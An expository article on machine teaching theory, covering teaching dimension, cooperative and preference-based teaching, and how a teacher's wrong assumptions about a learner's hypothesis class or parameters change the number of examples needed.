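# Machine teaching when the teacher is wrong about the learner's hypothesis class

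## How a teacher chooses examples for a learner it knows

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the right answer can lead a learner to it with as few examples as possible. This reverses the usual problem in machine learning, which is to find a rule that fits given data. The teacher starts with the rule and looks for data that will make the learner arrive at it. The teacher and the learner can each be a person or a program.

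A teacher who knows the rule may still have to teach it through examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows where the boundaries lie but can't copy that knowledge into the students' heads, so she has to choose which rocks to show them. In the paper's other case, the student is a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold to the mail it receives. The teacher is an attacker who knows the filter's algorithm and sends it specially designed emails until certain spam gets through.

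The classical results assume that the teacher knows a good deal about the learner, above all which rules the learner can consider. Real teachers may well be wrong about this. A geologist might classify samples by mineral content while her students look at colour, and the samples that would be ideal for a student who thinks as she does could then teach her students a different rule. The effect of such a mistake depends on how teaching works when the teacher is right about the learner, which is better understood.

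### The basic definitions

An example is an item x with a label y, and for now all labels are correct. A rule assigns a label to every item, and the hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner can consider. The target h* is the rule the teacher wants the learner to adopt. In the standard theory, h* is in H.

A consistent learner always holds some rule in H that agrees with every example it has received. Its other habits don't matter. If forty rules fit the examples so far, it may hold any of the forty, and the teacher has to plan for the worst of them. The rules that still fit make up the version space, which for a set D of examples is

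VS(D) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D }.

A new example can shrink the version space but never enlarge it. A teaching set for h* is a set of examples D that leaves only h* in the version space, so that VS(D) = {h*}. Every consistent learner given D must then hold h*. The teaching dimension of h* in H is the size of its smallest teaching set, or infinity if no finite teaching set exists. The teaching dimension of H is the largest teaching dimension of any hypothesis in H.

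Goldman and Kearns named the teaching dimension in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, presented at a conference in 1991 and published in a journal in 1995. They described it informally as the minimum number of instances a teacher must reveal to identify any target in the class uniquely. Shinohara and Miyano reached the idea independently of the journal version in *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1991), and Simon credits the formal model to both pairs in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025). *On Exact Specification by Examples* (1992), by Anthony, Brightwell, Cohen and Shawe-Taylor, is another early treatment.

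### Two points on a line

The standard illustration, used by Liu and Zhu (2015) in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, takes the integers from 1 to 10 and the rules that split them at a threshold θ. Each rule labels the integers below θ negative and the rest positive. There are eleven such rules, since θ can be any integer from 1 (all positive) to 11 (all negative).

Suppose the target is θ = 9. The teacher shows 8 with a negative label and 9 with a positive one. The negative example eliminates thresholds 1 to 8, because each of those rules would label 8 positive. The positive example eliminates 10 and 11. Only 9 remains, so these two examples are a teaching set.

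No smaller set or different pair works. The rules with thresholds 8 and 9 label only the number 8 differently, so a teacher who leaves out 8 cannot separate them. Likewise, separating thresholds 9 and 10 requires the number 9. Targets at the ends of the row need only one example because they have a neighbour on only one side. For instance, a negative label on 10 is enough to teach θ = 11.

With N points in the row instead of ten, there are N + 1 rules, and the two points on either side of the boundary still teach any interior threshold. A learner that receives random points must see both of these to be certain of the threshold. If each draw is uniform over the row, that takes 1.5N draws on average, which is 15 draws for ten points and 1.5 million for a million points.

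Requiring certainty puts random data at a disadvantage, so a fairer comparison allows a small error. Zhu and colleagues make this comparison for a threshold on the continuous interval from 0 to 1. With n random examples, the typical gap between neighbouring points is about 1/n, and the learner cannot tell where the threshold lies within the gap that contains it. Reaching an error of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. A learner that can choose which items to ask about needs around ten, because it can run a binary search that halves the remaining interval with every question. The teacher needs two examples, placed on either side of the threshold and no more than 0.001 apart, and two closer together are enough for an error of one in a billion.

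On a continuous line, two examples cannot teach a threshold exactly. However close together the teacher places them, infinitely many thresholds fit between them, and a consistent learner may hold any of those thresholds. Liu and Zhu point out that every target therefore has an infinite teaching dimension.

### Teaching as a covering problem

The argument about thresholds also applies to any class with finitely many rules. A rival is any rule in H other than the target. An example with item x and label h*(x) eliminates the rivals that give x a different label. The teacher can list the set of rivals that each available item eliminates, and must then find the fewest items whose sets together contain every rival. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem.

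Choosing examples is easy for thresholds because, on each side of the target, the sets of rivals that the examples eliminate nest inside one another. With the target at 9, a negative label on 3 eliminates thresholds 1 to 3, and a negative label on 8 eliminates 1 to 8. The teacher therefore needs only the example on each side that eliminates the most rivals. Most classes have no such order. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems contain set cover and are therefore NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. The teacher can instead pick, at each step, the example that eliminates the most surviving rivals. The resulting set of examples can be larger than the smallest one, by a factor of at most roughly the natural logarithm of the number of rivals.

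Some classes contain rules that take many examples to teach, even if the teacher has unlimited computation. One such class, defined on N items, consists of the N rules of the form "only item i is positive" and one more rule on which nothing is positive. Each of the first N rules can be taught with a single example, its one positive item. Teaching that nothing is positive takes all N items, because a negative label on item 7, for instance, eliminates the rule "only item 7 is positive" and no others.

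This class has the same number of rules as the thresholds on N points, but its teaching dimension is N instead of 2. Both classes also have a VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of 1. The VC dimension is the usual measure of how hard a class is to learn from random data, and it is the size of the largest group of items that the rules can label in every possible combination. So a teacher cannot determine from the VC dimension alone how many examples it will need.

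Simon calls the teaching dimensions of the original model intolerably large even for very simple classes, and theorists have proposed several variants that lower them. In recursive teaching, the teacher and the learner agree to start with the rules that are easiest to teach, then set them aside. In the class just described, the rules with one positive item come first, and each needs one example. That leaves only the rule with no positive items, which needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1. This works only if the learner knows that someone is teaching it and can draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out, which a consistent learner in the original sense does not do.

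Theorists have not settled how these numbers relate to the VC dimension d. Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) report in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* that the best proven upper bound on the size of the teaching set for a class's easiest rule grows as d², while the conjectured bound is proportional to d. Simon and Telle (2026) list the same question for recursive teaching as a big open problem in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*. In a variant called non-clashing teaching, no two rules may both agree with their two teaching sets combined, and the conjecture is that d examples always suffice. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) proved this conjecture for one family of classes drawn from planar graphs in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, but the general case remains open.

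All these calculations begin from a list of rivals, and that list is the hypothesis class with the target taken out. A teacher that has the wrong list can solve its covering problem perfectly and still leave the learner with rivals that were never on the list. Nor do the examples themselves give any sign of this, since they are correct and the target agrees with all of them. (A teacher that knows it lacks the list has a different problem, that of finding one set of examples to serve learners of several kinds.)

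### Learners that fit parameters

Consistent learners are convenient for proofs, but much of machine learning uses algorithms that adjust numerical parameters to minimise some measure of error, and that produce one rule even when many fit the data. Liu and Zhu worked out teaching dimensions for several of these algorithms.

Two examples can teach a support vector machine a threshold on a continuous line. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples on both sides. If the teacher gives it a negative example below the threshold and a positive example the same distance above, it puts the boundary exactly at the threshold. No finite number of examples could teach that threshold to every consistent learner. According to Zhu and colleagues, two points facing each other across a flat boundary in d dimensions are also enough, although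 the VC dimension of such boundaries is d + 1.

The most economical case is ridge regression, which predicts a number y from a list of features x as the product x·θ. The learner picks the parameters θ that minimise

½ Σ (xᵢ·θ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error on the examples. The second is a penalty on large parameters, and its strength λ is the regularisation weight. Without the penalty, a learner with d parameters needs d examples before the data determine a unique answer. With the penalty, Liu and Zhu proved that one example teaches any nonzero target θ*:

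x = aθ*, y = (λ + ‖x‖²)/a, where a is any nonzero number.

One example can do this because the penalty pulls the parameters towards zero in every direction the data don't constrain, so the learner's answer must lie along x. The teacher sets the direction by choosing x = aθ* and uses y to set the length. The true label, x·θ* = ‖x‖²/a, would leave the learner short of the target because the penalty shrinks its answer, so the teacher adds λ/a to the label to cancel the shrinkage exactly.

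The label is therefore false, meaning that the target would not produce it. A teacher restricted to true labels can bring the learner as close to θ* as it likes by making x large enough, but never exactly to θ*. Whether a false label is acceptable depends on the setting. Zhu and colleagues distinguish "honest" from "lying" teachers and remark that lying may raise ethical questions in education.

Other parameter-fitting learners can need more examples. Liu and Zhu found that teaching exact parameters to a support vector machine without an offset term takes λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up. For logistic regression, which fits probabilities to the labels, the number is λ‖θ*‖² divided by about 0.28, also rounded up. If λ‖θ*‖² is 5, the first learner needs 5 examples and the second needs 18. The examples can all be identical, but each pulls on the parameters with limited force, so the teacher must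 supply enough of them to balance the penalty. A teacher who cares only about the decision boundary needs one example for either learner.

Teaching with so few examples requires detailed knowledge of the learner's algorithm. The teacher must know which error measure the learner minimises and, to teach exact parameters, the value of λ. If the learner updates its parameters step by step, the teacher must also know its starting point and step size. Zhu and colleagues show the effect of a wrong λ in a case with one parameter. The target is θ* = 1, and the teacher, believing that λ = 1, shows x = 1 with the label y = 2. A ridge learner that has seen one example arrives at xy/(x² + λ), which is 2/2 = 1 if the teacher is right. If λ is really 2, the learner arrives at 2/3, and the teacher should have used the label 3 to reach the target.

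A teacher that is unsure of λ can't make up for it by adding examples, because no finite set teaches a nonzero target θ* exactly to ridge learners with different values of λ. To produce θ* exactly, the labels must offset a shrinkage of λθ*, and labels that do this for one value of λ are wrong for every other value.

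## The ways the assumed class can be wrong, and what each does to the example count

A teacher plans its examples for an assumed hypothesis class, A, but the learner's actual class, L, may be different. The teacher picks a teaching set D for the target h* in A, which is a set of correct examples that eliminates every other hypothesis in A. The effect of D on the learner depends on how L differs from A. L may be a smaller class that still contains h*, a larger class, or a class that lacks h*.

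Points in a row can illustrate all three cases. Let there be N points, and let the target label every point from w onwards positive and every earlier point negative, where w is neither the first nor the last point. In the figures below, N is 1,000 and w is 400. A learner might consider only thresholds. It might consider all single intervals, which are the rules that make one unbroken run of points positive, or it might consider all unions of at most two intervals. A threshold rule is an interval that runs to the end of the row, so each of these classes contains the one before it, and the target belongs to all three. (The rule on which nothing is positive counts as a member of each.)

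### A learner that considers fewer rules

If L is contained in A and includes the target h*, the planned teaching set D still works. Any rule in L that agrees with D is also in A, and h* is the only rule in A that agrees with D. Since h* is in L, it is the only rule left in the learner's version space.

Removing rules from a class therefore never raises its teaching dimension. Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, call this property monotonicity and describe it as well known and trivial to see. So a teacher that assumes the learner considers extra rules will still succeed, but it may show more examples than necessary. If the learner considers only thresholds and the teacher plans for single intervals, the teacher shows one extra example. If the teacher plans for unions of two intervals, it shows all 1,000 points, although two would have been enough and a threshold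 learner choosing its own questions would have needed about ten.

### A learner that considers more rules

Suppose that L contains every rule in A and some others. D still eliminates every rival in A, but the teacher did not choose it to eliminate the additional rules, so any that agree with D remain. The mistake increases the example count by the smallest number of further examples that eliminates all the remaining rules other than the target.

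A teacher who assumes thresholds might show the usual pair, 399 negative and 400 positive, to a learner that considers single intervals. Only the intervals that start at 400 fit both examples. There are 601 of these, one for each possible endpoint from 400 to 1,000, and only the last is the target. The learner may hold the rule that 400 alone is positive, which is wrong about 600 points. Yet one more example, 1,000 positive, eliminates all 600 incorrect intervals. The number of remaining rules is therefore a poor guide to how many more examples the teacher needs to eliminate the incorrect ones.

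Three examples are also the fewest that can teach this target to an interval learner. The interval from 399 to 1,000 differs from the target only at 399, the interval from 401 to 1,000 only at 400, and the interval from 400 to 999 only at 1,000. Only an example at the point where an interval differs from the target can rule that interval out, so the teacher has to show all three points.

With unions of two intervals, every point in the row has a rival that differs from the target only at that point, so the teacher has to show all N points. Making any point before 400 positive adds a single point to the target, which gives a union of at most two intervals. Making any point from 400 onwards negative either splits the target's run in two or trims one end of it, and the result is again in the class. The threshold pair therefore leaves 998 examples missing. Until the teacher supplies some of them,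 the learner may hold the rule that makes 1 to 398 and 400 positive and everything else negative, which fits both examples but is wrong about all the other 998 points.

| Learner's class | Number of rules | VC dimension | Examples that teach the target | Still missing after the threshold pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1,001 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Single intervals | 500,501 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unions of at most two intervals | about 41.6 billion | 4 | 1,000 | 998 |

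The VC dimension changes much less than the example count. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold can make the left point of a pair positive and the right one negative. It is 2 for single intervals, which can label two points in every way but can't label three points positive, negative, positive. It is 4 for unions of two intervals, which can label four points in every way but fail on five, where alternating labels that start with a positive would require three separate intervals. The VC dimension of the third class is thus four times that of the first, while the target takes 500 times as many examples to teach. A teacher who knew only that the learner's class had a slightly higher VC dimension could not tell how many examples to add.

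Much of this increase in examples comes from requiring the learner to end up with exactly the target. If the teacher will accept an error on 1% of the points, it can show 399, 400 and 1,000 and space out other examples so that there are never more than ten unseen points in a row. A union of two intervals can then differ from the target in only one of the gaps, since each gap where it differs requires an additional interval. This takes 93 examples, which is far fewer than 1,000 but still many more than two. The teacher has no reason to show them unless it knows that the learner's class is larger.

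The number of extra examples can also exceed the difference between the two teaching dimensions, because the teacher may have chosen its first examples badly. Suppose A contains the target and one rival, which disagree on items 1 and 2, and the teacher shows item 1. If L contains a second rival that disagrees with the target only on item 2, the teacher must now show item 2 as well. Item 2 alone would have eliminated both rivals. The teacher has used two examples, although one is enough to teach the target in either class.

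Often neither class contains the other. The geologist may consider mineral rules that her students would never think of, while they consider colour rules that she would never think of. As long as both classes contain the target, she may give unnecessary examples to rule out the mineral rules, and the only wrong rules that can still fit all her examples are the colour rules.

### A learner that lacks the target

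If h* is not in L, no teaching set exists, because the version space contains only rules from the learner's class. The standard theory assumes that this case does not occur. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) calls this assumption the realizable setting, meaning that some rule in the learner's class labels every item correctly, and describes it as typical of the machine teaching literature.

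More examples can make matters worse here. Suppose the learner considers only intervals of at most 500 points. The target, which makes 601 points positive, is then outside the class. After the threshold pair, the learner holds some interval that starts at 400 and ends no later than 899. The best of these misclassifies 101 points, the fewest any rule in the class can. If the teacher then adds 1,000 as a positive example, which a single-interval learner would need, no rule in the class fits all three examples, because no interval of at most 500 points contains both 400 and 1,000. The definition of a consistent learner does not cover how it handles such a contradiction.

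### Learners that share an ordering with the teacher

The counts so far are for the worst consistent learner. A learner that considers 41.6 billion rules may strongly prefer some of them over others. Suppose it chooses a threshold rule whenever one fits the examples, an interval only if no threshold fits, and a union only if no interval fits. After seeing 399 labeled negative and 400 labeled positive, this learner chooses the target, so the teacher who wrongly assumed thresholds has taught it with two examples instead of 1,000.

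Gao and colleagues built a teaching model on this idea. In preference-based teaching, the teacher and the learner agree on a hypothesis class and also on an ordering of its rules, and the learner always holds the most preferred rule that fits. The ordering may leave some pairs of rules unranked, but it can't run in a circle. The examples no longer have to separate the target from every rival. They can ignore any rule that the learner likes less than the target, so the number of examples is

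TD(h*, H without the rules to which the learner prefers h*).

The savings can be very large. If the learner prefers whichever threshold makes the fewest points positive, one example, 400 positive, teaches the target. It eliminates all thresholds above 400, and the learner prefers 400 to any threshold below it. Gao and colleagues apply the same approach on a continuous line, to intervals that start at 0 and end at some point a below 1. If the learner prefers shorter intervals, one positive example at a is enough, while in the classical model no finite number is. They also show that six examples are enough to teach any half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) in any number of dimensions.

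In recursive teaching, the teacher and learner each derive such an ordering from the class itself by repeatedly setting aside the rules that are easiest to teach, so they don't have to agree on it separately. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) arrange the rules in a hierarchy with one level for each round. The teacher has to separate a target only from rules on its own level and later ones. For finite classes, Gao and colleagues show that recursive teaching needs the same worst-case number of examples as the best possible preference ordering.

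A class of N single-item rules plus an "empty" rule that labels every item negative shows how much cooperation can reduce the example count. A consistent learner needs N examples to identify the empty rule, while recursive teaching needs none. Zilles and colleagues observe that a learner who expects help can settle on the empty rule after one negative example, because a helpful teacher would have shown the positive item if there were one.

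For a learner without this expectation, the one negative example in the short set eliminates a single rule and leaves N, of which N − 1 are wrong. With 1,000 items, a learner that picks at random from the remaining rules has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the target. If it prefers rules with a positive item, it will choose a wrong one until the teacher has shown every item.

Each wrong rule in that class misjudges only one item, but wrong rules in other classes can misjudge more. Zilles and colleagues also consider strings of bits and rules that require certain bits to have certain values. Suppose the teacher shows 0100 and 0111, both positive. Most people, they presume, would conclude that the first bit must be 0 and the second must be 1, because a helpful teacher would have varied any bit that didn't matter. Two examples are enough to teach any rule in this class to a learner that reasons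 this way, however long the strings are. In contrast, the hardest rule, which no string satisfies, has a classical teaching dimension of 2^n for strings of n bits.

After seeing 0100 and 0111, a merely consistent learner may still choose any of four rules. It may require the first bit to be 0 and the second to be 1, require only one of these, or call every string positive, which is wrong for 12 of the 16 strings. To exclude the three wrong rules, the teacher would have to add two negative examples, 1100 and 0000, which each differ from 0100 in one of the first two bits.

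A cooperative teacher and learner can still fail if they follow different conventions. In Balbach's model, which Zilles and colleagues describe, the learner draws conclusions from the number of examples. If it has seen two, it discards every rule that the teacher could have taught with one. This learner needs two negative examples to reach the empty rule. If the teacher expects it to reason from the content of the examples, and so stops after the first, the learner is left with the same N candidates that an uncooperative learner would have.

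### Cooperation between different classes

A cooperative teacher can use smaller teaching sets, but it must be right about the learner's preference ordering as well as its class. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) bring the main models into one framework in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*. They stress that the teacher and learner use the same preference function in this framework, as in the earlier models. When the learner has no preferences, the framework reduces to the classical model.

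A teacher who overestimates the class always succeeds with a consistent learner, but can fail under the second assumption, where learners derive their ordering from their own class. For example, thresholds on three points give four rules. Two of them, "all positive" and "all negative", have a teaching dimension of 1 and go on the first level of the recursive hierarchy. The other two, "positive from 2 onwards" and "positive from 3 onwards", differ only at point 2. So the teacher conveys "positive from 2 onwards" with one example, point 2 labelled positive, and relies on the learner to rule out "all positive" because that rule would have called for a different example.

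Now suppose the learner considers only two of the four rules, "all positive" and "positive from 2 onwards". Both are on the same level of its own hierarchy, and it needs point 1 to tell them apart. The teacher has shown it point 2, which both rules label positive, so the learner has learned nothing. The classical teaching set, point 1 negative and point 2 positive, would have worked.

In another of their models, Zilles and colleagues found that a smaller class can require more examples. In subset teaching, the teacher and learner reduce each rule's teaching set to the smallest part that belongs to no other rule's teaching set, then repeat this with the reduced sets. In the class of all rules on 1,000 items that make at most two of them positive, two examples are enough for any rule. Without the empty rule, which makes no item positive, some of the remaining rules need 999. Zilles and colleagues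 explain that a cooperative teacher picks examples that separate the target from the rules most similar to it, and these examples lose their meaning for a learner that never considered those similar rules.

A teacher who assumes the learner's class contains the empty rule will convey "only item 1 is positive" by showing item 1 as positive and item 2 as negative. If the class lacks the empty rule, the learner won't recognise these two examples as a signal for any rule. If it then falls back on keeping every rule consistent with them, 998 rivals remain, each of which makes item 1 and one unseen item positive.

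A fixed ordering is safer. If the teacher and learner agree on an ordering of the rules in advance, and the learner keeps it when rules drop out of its class, the teacher's examples still work, for the same reason as before.

### Extra examples and private codes

Theorists have to prevent the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code. The two could number the rules and the items and agree that item j stands for rule j, and one example would then be enough to teach any rule in any class. Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, proposed a model in which the teacher can tailor its examples to a particular learner but can't collude with it. Zilles and colleagues state the condition as a requirement that the teacher choose examples that agree with the target, and that the learner still arrive at the target if it also receives any other correct examples.

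The numbering code fails this test because adding a correctly labelled item k to item j gives the learner the signals for two different rules. Recursive and preference-based teaching pass. Subset teaching fails, as thresholds on three points show. Point 1 labelled negative can stand for "positive from 2 onwards", and point 3 labelled positive can stand for "positive from 3 onwards". Both examples are true of both rules, so a learner that receives them together can't tell which rule the teacher meant. Zilles and colleagues consider the test too strict because it prevents a learner from assuming that every example it sees was chosen to be helpful.

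Apart from any concern about codes, the condition is useful to a teacher who is unsure of the class because it lets the teacher add examples as a precaution without doing harm. A teacher who can't tell whether the learner considers thresholds or intervals can show 399, 400 and 1,000, and the third example won't change what a threshold learner concludes. Consistent learners always satisfy the condition. With a subset learner, an example added as a precaution may change what the examples convey.

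The condition still doesn't help a cooperative pair whose classes differ. Zilles and colleagues remark that a teacher and learner using the numbering code might be unable to agree on an order in practice, for instance because a human teacher may not represent a concept the way the machine does. Their own models have the advantage of not needing an agreed order, but both sides must still compute the teaching sets from the same rules and the same items. A human and a machine that represent concepts differently may not share those either.

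A learner can sometimes correct for the mismatch itself. Zhu and colleagues show this for the ridge learner whose teacher assumed the wrong regularisation weight. If the learner knows which weight the teacher assumed, it can recover the target by working out what a learner with that weight would have concluded. It then replaces the teacher's label of 2 with 3, the label that leads its own algorithm to the target.

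The same method works on the row of points. A learner that considers unions of two intervals, and knows that its teacher assumes only thresholds, can adopt the threshold that fits the two examples. It then needs no more examples than a threshold learner. But it has to know what the teacher assumes, and its own class has to contain the target.

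## One fixed set of examples for a learner of unknown kind

A teacher that is unsure of the learner's hypothesis class can list the classes the learner might have and look for a single set of examples that works for all of them. Let the candidates be H₁ to Hₖ, where each contains the target and has a teaching set of t examples. The teacher is oblivious, meaning that it fixes its examples in advance and never sees how the learner responds.

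One set works for every candidate if it eliminates every rival in every class. This is the same covering problem as before, with the rivals from all k classes on one list. Combining the k teaching sets always solves it, so the teacher never needs more than tk examples. It may need far fewer if the sets overlap, as they do for thresholds and single intervals.

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in the worst case, a fixed set of examples must include every item. It constructs two families of candidate classes for which this is true, even though every class has a VC dimension of 1 and the teacher knows the full list of candidates.

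### Learners that use different features

In one family, each learner considers only decision stumps on a single feature. A decision stump compares that feature with a threshold and ignores everything else about the item. The teacher knows that the learner uses one of k features but doesn't know which. With k = 3, there are six items:

| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
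| P1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | positive |
| P2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | positive |
| P3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | positive |
| N1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | negative |
| N2 | −2 | −1 | −3 | negative |
| N3 | −2 | −3 | −1 | negative |

The target labels an item positive if all its features are above zero. Any of the three learners can represent this rule by setting a threshold at 0 on its own feature.

A teacher who knows that the learner uses feature 1 needs two examples, P1 and N1. The positive label on P1 eliminates every threshold at 1 or higher, and the negative label on N1 eliminates every threshold below −1. The remaining thresholds give the same labels to the six items. The examples are P2 and N2 for a learner that uses feature 2, and P3 and N3 for one that uses feature 3.

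A teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses has to show all six examples. If the teacher leaves out P2, a learner that uses feature 2 can put its threshold at 1.5. This threshold fits P1 and P3, whose values on feature 2 are 2 and 3, and all the negative examples, but it misclassifies P2. If the teacher leaves out N2 instead, the learner can put its threshold at −1.5 and misclassify N2. The same argument applies to features 1 and 3.

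For a general k, the features of item Pᵢ are the numbers 2, 3, ..., k in order, with a 1 inserted in the i-th place, and Nᵢ is the same item with the signs reversed. Among the positive items, only Pᵢ has a value below 2 on feature i, so the same proof works. Each learner needs two examples, but a set that works for every learner needs 2k, which is 1,000 when there are 500 features.

A teacher in this position cannot simply pick items close to the true boundary, because closeness depends on the feature the learner uses. Each positive item contains the numbers from 1 to k in a different order, so all of them are equally far from the origin, and no item stands out as borderline when considered as a whole. P1, for example, is borderline for a learner that uses feature 1 but easy for one that uses feature 3.

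How badly a smaller set fails depends on which examples it happens to include. If the teacher shows only P1 and N1, a learner that uses another feature can get at most one item wrong. If the teacher shows only P3 and N3, a learner that uses feature 2 can put its threshold at 2.5 and get both P1 and P2 wrong. With k features, if the teacher shows only Pₖ and Nₖ, the learner may get k − 1 of the k positive items wrong.

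The proof also relies on the learner choosing the worst threshold that fits the examples, which many real algorithms don't do. P1 and N1 have opposite values on every feature, so a support vector machine would put its threshold at 0 whichever feature it used. This one pair would then teach the target to all k learners. The lower bound applies to a teacher who can't assume anything about how the learner chooses among the thresholds that fit.

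### Learners that doubt different items

The same problem can arise even when the teacher shares the learner's features. In the other family that Dasgupta and colleagues constructed, all learners represent the items the same way, but each allows exceptions among different items.

A guide wants to convince a visitor that none of the twelve kinds of berry in a wood is poisonous. Four kinds are red, four are blue and four are black. The visitor believes that at most one kind is poisonous, and is sure what colour it would be. If the guide knows that this colour is red, they only need to say that the four red kinds are safe. If the guide doesn't know the colour, they have to go through all twelve. If they left out a blue kind, a visitor worried about blue berries could still believe that kind was poisonous without contradicting anything the guide had said.

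In the general version there are N items, and the target is the empty rule, which labels every item negative. The teacher divides the items into k equal groups. The learner's class contains the empty rule and, for each item in one of the groups, a rule that labels only that item positive. A teacher who knows which group it is needs N/k examples, but one who doesn't must show all N, which is again tk. If each group is a single item, one example is enough when the teacher knows the group, but a teacher who doesn't must still show all N.

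The union of these classes is the full class of N single-item rules plus the empty rule. Splitting that class into k pieces makes each piece k times easier to teach, but only if the teacher knows which piece the learner has.

### Why this is no better than random examples

Most real problems have too many items to list, and a teacher will usually accept a small error. Dasgupta and colleagues extend their result to such problems by sampling. Suppose items are drawn from some probability distribution, the learner's class has VC dimension d, and the tolerated error is ε. The teacher draws on the order of d/ε items at random and treats them as the only items. By standard results in learning theory, with high probability, any rule in the class that agrees with the target on all these items will have an error of at most ε on new ones. The class can label m sampled items in only about mᵈ different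 ways, so it is also effectively finite, and the definitions for finite classes apply.

An oblivious teacher who must label all of this sample shows the learner on the order of d/ε examples. Since the sample was drawn at random, the teacher is just giving the learner random labelled examples.

The single-item rules give the same figure more directly. With 1,000 equally likely items, a learner that is wrong about one of them has an error of 0.001. A teacher who wants the error to be smaller than that, and doesn't know which items the learner doubts, has to show all 1,000. With thresholds on a line, two chosen examples did the work of about 1,000 random ones, but that whole advantage came from knowing the class. (The match is in order of magnitude. Random draws with repeats would take about 7,500 tries to hit all 1,000 items, so the teacher still saves something by never repeating itself.)

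In both families, the bound depends on the teacher refusing to accept an error on even one item. If the teacher of single-item rules tolerates one wrong item in 1,000, it doesn't have to show any examples, because no rule in any candidate class is wrong about more than one item. With decision stumps and the same tolerance, P1 and N1 are enough. The result shows that for any tolerance, there are simple classes that use all of it. A teacher with a particular list of candidates may have a much easier covering problem, and it should check this before deciding to show everything.

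The same paper shows that knowing the VC dimension and the size of the teaching sets doesn't help an oblivious teacher avoid the bound, but that testing the learner between examples does.

### Many known learners and one lesson

The teacher in these constructions is unsure what kind of rule the learner considers. It might instead be unsure only of a number, such as the learner's initial guess or the strength of its regularisation. Zhu, Liu and Lopes studied this case in *No Learner Left Behind* (2017), but they described it as a teacher that knows all its learners exactly and has to give them all the same examples. Finding one set for many known learners is the same problem as finding one set for a single learner that could be any of them.

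The class teaching dimension, where "class" means a group of learners taught together, is the size of the smallest set of examples that brings even the worst learner within a tolerance ε of the target. Adding learners to the class never lowers this number, and increasing ε never raises it.

Their simplest learners estimate the mean of a normal distribution from numbers that the teacher picks. Such a learner starts with a guess μ₀ and updates it by Bayes' rule. If σ² is the variance of the data and σ₀² is the variance of the learner's prior, its estimate after n numbers is

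(σ₀² Σxᵢ + σ² μ₀) / (σ₀² n + σ²).

When the two variances are equal, this simplifies to (Σxᵢ + μ₀)/(n + 1), the ordinary average of the n examples and the learner's initial guess μ₀.

If the teacher knows the learner's initial guess, one example is enough. Suppose the true mean is 5 and the learner's guess is 4. The teacher shows the number 6, and the learner averages it with the guess to get 5. Like the false label for the ridge learner, the 6 overshoots the true value to cancel the learner's bias.

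Now let the initial guesses range from 4 to 6. All the learners see the same numbers, so the sum Σxᵢ is the same for each, and the estimates of the two extreme learners differ by 2/(n + 1) whatever numbers the teacher chooses. The teacher does best by placing these two estimates at equal distances on either side of the target, which leaves each of them off by 1/(n + 1) and everyone else closer. Zhu, Liu and Lopes measure failure as a squared distance, so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 means that each learner must end up within 0.1 of the true mean. Therefore n + 1 must be at least 10, and the teacher needs 9 examples. If it shows the number 5 nine times, the learner that started at 4 ends at 4.9 and the one that started at 6 ends at 5.1.

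For guesses that range from μ_L to μ_U, the same steps give

n ≥ ((μ_U − μ_L)/(2√ε) − 1) · σ²/σ₀²,

rounded up, and never less than 1 unless every learner is already close enough. With equal variances and ε = 0.01, a spread of 2 takes 9 examples and a spread of 20 takes 99. A spread of up to 0.4 takes only one. How many learners there are makes no difference, because the two at the extremes determine the count.

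The factor σ²/σ₀² measures how much weight the learners give their initial guesses relative to a single example. If the prior variance is a tenth of the data variance, this weight is ten times what it is when the two variances are equal, and the count for a spread of 2 rises from 9 to 90.

These figures are for a teacher who knows that it is unsure. A teacher who is confidently wrong needs more examples. Suppose it believes that the learner's guess is 4 when it is really 6. It shows the number 6, assumes that the learner is now at 5, and shows 5 from then on. After n examples the learner's estimate is off by 2/(n + 1), so it takes 19 examples instead of 9 to come within 0.1. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, derive this result for a wrong initial guess and a similar one for a learner whose prior is firmer or weaker than the teacher assumed.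 In both cases, a teacher with correct beliefs could have taught the learner exactly with one example. With the mistaken teacher, the learner never quite reaches the target, but its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Ridge learners with different penalties

No finite set of examples teaches a nonzero target exactly to two ridge learners with different regularisation weights, so the teacher has to accept some error. With a single parameter, a ridge learner with weight λ estimates the parameter as p/(λ + s), where p is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ and s is the sum of the squares xᵢ².

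The teacher can bring both learners close to the target by making s large, because the difference between their weights then matters less. Zhu, Liu and Lopes don't allow x to be larger than 1 in size, so each example adds at most 1 to s. (Without this limit, one example with an enormous x could swamp any penalty.) The count for weights between λ_L and λ_U is then

n ≥ (λ_U − λ_L)|θ*|/(2√ε) − (λ_L + λ_U)/2,

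again rounded up, with a minimum of one example if the target isn't already within the tolerance of zero.

A simulation used 1,000 ridge learners whose penalty weights ranged from 0.1 to 10. With a target of 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 49.5 − 5.05 = 44.45, which rounds up to 45 examples. All 45 are the same example, x = 1 with the label 1.101. The learner with the weakest penalty ends up at about 1.10 and the one with the strongest at about 0.90, the two edges of the tolerated range.

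### Splitting the learners into groups

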